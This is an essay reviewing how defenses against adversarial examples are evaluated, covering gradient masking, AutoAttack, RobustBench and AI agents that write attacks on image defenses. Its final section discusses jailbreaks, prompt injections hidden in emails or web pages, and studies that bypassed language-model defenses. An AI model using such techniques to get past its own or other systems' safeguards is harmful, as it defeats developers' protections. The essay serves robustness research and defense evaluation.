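In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini found serious flaws in the evaluation of the Sabre defense, which pointed clearly to gradient masking. The cause was a bug in the original evaluation code. After Carlini fixed one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

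Diallo and Patras responded by modifying the defense and adding a component that the original paper hadn't described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version and brought accuracy below the baseline by changing one more line. After Carlini posted these results on 6 May 2024, Diallo and Patras changed the defense again. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, which returned accuracy to 0%.

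Diallo and Patras deserve credit for making their code public, which let Carlini locate the fault exactly. Repairing a defense after an attack is a normal part of research, but the repairs couldn't validate the published figures, which came from the original code. A defense with a new component also needs a new evaluation.

### Defenses that pass the checks

Signs of gradient masking revealed Sabre's weakness, but a defense without these signs may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defenses satisfy every item, and they point out that adversarial training fails to satisfy them all despite being one of the strongest known defenses. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in some evaluation they knew of, and in the first item they tell readers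 not to follow the list mindlessly.

Some researchers have nevertheless treated passing such checks as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues this way. Their counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, shows none of the signs. It adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, and it kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD. A version with noise in its weights kept 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, the noisy network kept only 44.50%, so it was less robust than the network without noise.

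Testers who followed the guide's separate advice to average over a defense's randomness would have caught this. The mistake was to rely on the warning signs alone. Researchers still have no general replacement for them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, finds no single procedure for gradient masking that covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

The checks can also miss problems in models without randomness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examines four defenses that showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, even though earlier tests had overestimated their robustness. One part of the attack's loss had a much larger gradient than the rest and pulled the attack in a poor direction. The attack still made progress, so it showed no obvious sign of failure.

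*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) is perhaps the clearest example of a paper whose evaluation was good but still fell short. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri trained a separate detector for each class to recognize genuine images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. They used these detectors in two classifiers. In the integrated classifier, an ordinary network chooses a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative classifier has no ordinary network. It chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

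Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and initially expected the defense to withstand their attacks. The designers had tested the detectors individually, then attacked the full system with a loss function made for it. But increasing that loss didn't always bring the attack closer to success. Once the integrated classifier labels a cat as a dog, the attack only has to satisfy the dog detector. The designers' loss instead rewarded raising the highest score among all the wrong classes, so the attack might use its allowed perturbation on the truck detector. Against the generative classifier, the attack could raise every detector's score equally. If the scores for cat and dog went from 5 and 3 to 9 and 7, the loss would increase but the label would still be cat.

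Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time. For the integrated classifier, they first made the ordinary network choose that label and then raised the score of the matching detector. They took 100 PGD steps for each wrong label and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of legitimate images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated classifier and from 55% to 37% for the generative one.

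They then applied the guide's checks to their own attack. Using 200 steps and ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This suggests that the attack maximizes its loss well, but it doesn't show that the loss is the right one to maximize.

### Planting adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any newly invented attack on a deliberately vulnerable model. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea to test whether an attack is strong enough for a particular defense. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack can find it.

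For each test image, they keep every layer of the network except the last, so anything in those layers that hinders the attack remains. They generate random variants of the image, some well inside the budget and at least one at its edge. They then train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner variants, and another to the variants at the edge. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each variant at the edge is an adversarial example within the budget. Otherwise, they skip the image.

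The test score is the share of images on which the original attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, and if these do nearly as well, the test was too easy to count. A test that is too hard would be unfair to good attacks, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate.

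Detectors need two versions of the test, one in which the planted example must evade the detector and one in which the example must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two themselves:

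| Defense | Original test score | Problem with the original attack | Claimed robust accuracy | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.04 | Part of the network kept changing during the attack | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.26 and 0.63 | The attack ignored the detector | 99% | Below 12% |

The test also flagged a defense that had reportedly passed several of the older checks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and unbounded attacks always succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues give the defense's accuracy as 32.32% under the original PGD attack and 0.71% under a stronger one.

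In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. In the other, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model when the model was already wrong. The test can't reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images.

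A failed test is also hard to interpret. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses still scored below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks exist, and the attackers of one defense had already said so, but the test may also have been too hard in some cases. All thirteen defenses were much weaker than claimed, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. The test also assumes that the network's last layer is linear, and designers who use something else have to build their own version of the test.

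## What the guide changed in peer review, RobustBench and later evaluations

By early 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defense included an adaptive attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues put the share at close to zero in 2017 and one third in 2018, and they partly credit "community efforts and guidelines" for the increase. To find out whether better tests had led to better defenses, they chose thirteen defenses recently accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each built on a different idea. They broke all thirteen, and in most cases the defended model was no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

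Tramèr et al. (2020) chose thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select the easy targets afterwards. Twelve of the thirteen teams that designed the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to this mistake, because they usually showed only the final, successful attack and not how it was found. Their paper therefore describes each attack from the first reading of the defense onward, including the initial guesses about its weak point.

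### Why reviewers accepted weak evaluations

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) admits he expected the answer to be "undeniably". Ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, a big improvement. But the defenses failed for the same reason as those of 2018. They made gradient descent difficult, although their papers argued at length that they didn't.

Carlini gives three reasons why top conferences kept accepting such papers: good evaluations are difficult, especially for machine-learning researchers with no training in security; too few reviewers are qualified; and conferences receive many defense papers. The most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred. Suppose a conference gets 80, assigns three reviewers to each, and half of its reviewers can judge a robustness test. About ten papers will then have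 no qualified reviewer, and some of those will probably be accepted.

The last reason is that someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Strong attacks take time, and designers have little reason to spend that time unless reviewers insist. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

Reviewers also tended to reject papers with modest claims. According to Carlini, the only apparent way to get a defense accepted was to claim it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. That discourages the narrow, precise claims the guide asks for. The problem continued after 2020, since a leading security conference accepted the Sabre defense for 2024.

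It is impossible to say how much of the improvement in testing came from the guide. Before it existed, a third of the defenses counted in 2018 had adaptive tests, and that year's prize-winning attack paper and Carlini's web page recommended the same practice. Tramèr and colleagues credit guidelines in general, but three of the four had helped write this one, so they were not neutral judges. The thirteen defenses they studied can't show how much the guide helped, because at least one dates from 2018. Five others came out in 2020, probably late enough for their designers to have read the guide, and those five failed too. From this evidence, I think the guide helped make adaptive testing normal but did not make the tests good.

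### AutoAttack

If qualified reviewers are scarce, a test that anyone can run is valuable. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published one in 2020. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and it puts several of the guide's recommendations into software:

| Attack | How it works | Recommendation it follows |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | Runs PGD and adjusts the step size automatically | Don't rely on settings chosen for other models |
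| APGD, difference of logits ratio | Runs the same search with a different loss | Use attacks that differ from each other |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | Try targeted attacks too |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | Try at least one gradient-free attack |

The second loss guards against a simple way to mask gradients. Let $z_i$ be the model's score for class $i$, and let $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ be the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is

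$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The loss becomes positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct class $y$. Suppose a model gives the correct class a score of 5 and two other classes scores of 3 and 1. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, neither the model's answers nor the loss changes. But cross-entropy depends on the predicted probability of the correct class. The multiplication raises that probability from about 0.87 to a number the computer rounds to 1, so PGD loses its gradient, as it did on the ballot networks.

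AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail, which is the per-image counting that the guide recommends. The RobustBench project's instructions, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, give an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first attack succeeds on 19 of those, leaving 27, or 54% of the 50. The second succeeds on one more, lowering robust accuracy to 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from a standard library lowered it only to 58%.

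*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that AutoAttack, in its original large-scale test, lowered almost all the robustness figures that the defenses' designers had published. Some defenses lost nearly all their claimed robustness. On the RobustBench leaderboard, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a defense from ICLR 2020, has a robust accuracy of 0.26%, and the defense by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues has 0.28%, compared with 0% for an undefended network. A reviewer with no experience of attacks could have found both failures by running AutoAttack.

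An attack's strength depends on how well it is implemented, so two papers can report the same attack but have run very different tests. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

### How RobustBench uses a fixed test

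RobustBench is a public leaderboard and collection of robust models. Its organizers run AutoAttack themselves on the models that designers submit, and they require a public paper describing the method. If designers supply a score without sharing their model, the organizers label the score "unverified" and may later remove it.

The guide's clearest influence on an institution is at RobustBench, which accepts only models that satisfy three restrictions. The model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimization loop (a search on each input before answering). RobustBench cites the guide in explaining that defenses that break these rules, unless they come with provable guarantees, often just make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

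Croce and colleagues explain why each kind of model would make the scores unreliable. If a model's gradients are zero, a tester needs either gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize because each component needs its own substitute. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the model may classify an image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. An optimization loop makes computing gradients very difficult or computationally intensive. The organizers concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since they would exclude a randomized defense that worked, but they preferred that to listing defenses with greatly inflated scores.

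They also turned the guide's comparison of black-box and white-box attacks into an automatic warning, which appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. A k-Winners-Take-All model prompted the idea. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.50%, and using 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks on any model listed on RobustBench. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has obtained in separate columns, and ranks models by the lowest score.

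The leading score for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images and presented at ICML in 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in this category in July 2026, none from after 2024. The plain 2018 version of adversarial training scores 44.04%, so the method, which survived that year's attacks, has improved a great deal. It still lowers accuracy on clean images, where the leading network gets 93.68% and the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. Bunzel complains that robustness papers almost never report the second figure.

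### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

The extra column matters even among models that satisfy the restrictions. Some entries on the leaderboard add a component to a network that is also listed on its own, which makes it possible to see what the component contributes. These are the robust accuracies that RobustBench gives for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench for CIFAR-100:

| Added component and original network | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
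|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on Peng and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on Wang and colleagues (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, on Rebuffi and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The neural ODE component passes the features through a differential equation designed to be stable. In all four rows, the modified network appears more robust than the original under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack reduces its robustness below the original's. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was AutoAttack's APGD combined with BPDA. For the neural ODE, it was AutoAttack plus adversarial examples transferred from the original network. The guide recommends both BPDA and transfer attacks,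 but AutoAttack's standard set includes neither.

The automatic warning appears on the neural ODE entry but not on the MeanSparse entries. AutoAttack overestimated the MeanSparse models' robust accuracy by only two or three points, a small error compared with those in many of the papers Tramèr and colleagues examined. But it changed the ranking. Bunzel, who uses only the AutoAttack column, names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, while it is second on the leaderboard.

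Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), AutoAttack's full set of four attacks found no adversarial examples that its two APGD attacks had missed, which the paper takes as consistent with no gradient masking. That reading is reasonable for the ordinary adversarially trained networks the paper studies. For a network with an unusual component, agreement among the four attacks would be weaker evidence, because all four may miss the same adversarial examples.

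### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Leaderboard scores are comparable only if every model takes the same test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. RobustBench's organizers respond, in instructions reproduced on ecosyste.ms, that testers can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restrict which models they accept.

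The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The restrictions exclude many of the defenses that most need a tailored attack, including the noise-adding detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The remaining defenses are mostly variants of adversarial training, and for these AutoAttack's result is usually close to that of a tailored attack. RobustBench's organizers also treat adaptive attacks as a complement to their test, and the table above shows why these are needed. A good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a defense with a new kind of component is robust.

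The claim that only a person can tailor an attack is more doubtful. An AI agent that reads a defense's paper and code and writes an attack for it is automating the work that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do this. The agent receives a description of an image defense and its code, and must produce adversarial examples that fool the defense.

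Of the benchmark's 75 defenses, 24 come from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze. The other 51 are real research code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper how they found this code. They started with nearly all 612,495 papers posted on arXiv over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently varied defense papers that had published their code, as the guide asks. They could get the code running for only 46 of these papers. The code for the rest usually needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

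The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the exercise defenses but only 37% of the real ones:

| Agent | Exercise defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but more than twice as successful on real code. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with messy research software. People attacking these defenses face it too, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

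A successful attack doesn't prove that the original defense fails, because some of the implementations are simplified or have poorly chosen settings. The models may also have seen previously published attacks on some of the defenses in training. Such exposure probably made little difference in the earlier tests, where giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

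These results are old by late 2026. The newest model in the public logs of *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025, so the 37% is best read as a floor for what current agents could do. More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that any new defense should, at a minimum, have to withstand such agent-designed attacks. Inventing a better general attack is a different task from breaking one particular defense, but researchers used to do that work themselves too. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed set of attacks is enough, but their stronger claim, that tailoring can't be automated, now looks doubtful.

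### Language-model defenses

Many researchers now work on defending language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers testing these defenses have forgotten what the field learned from testing image defenses. Many use a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. Others run general-purpose attacks with little computing power and don't adapt them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

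They attribute the decline partly to a lack of good tools. For images, PGD takes little compute and finds adversarial examples far better than any person could, so a tester only needs to write a short program. Automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of compute and tuning, and often do worse than skilled people. Reusing old prompts is much easier, but a defense can pass such a test just by blocking those prompts. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defenses they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

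The guide's principles are easier to apply to these defenses than its numerical checks. A tester can still state a threat model and use knowledge of how the defense works to attack it. But a prompt has no obvious equivalent of ε = 8/255, so the tester has no simple way to enlarge the budget until every attack must succeed, which makes a failed attack harder to interpret.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, reports adaptive attacks on several benchmarks. No attack succeeded on two of them. The defense's designers also tried an existing adaptive attack, AutoDojo, on a third benchmark, but left it out of their reported adaptive tests because it did little better than the original attacks. They acknowledge that this result applies only to the attack and model they tried, and that a broader evaluation would need more effective attacks.
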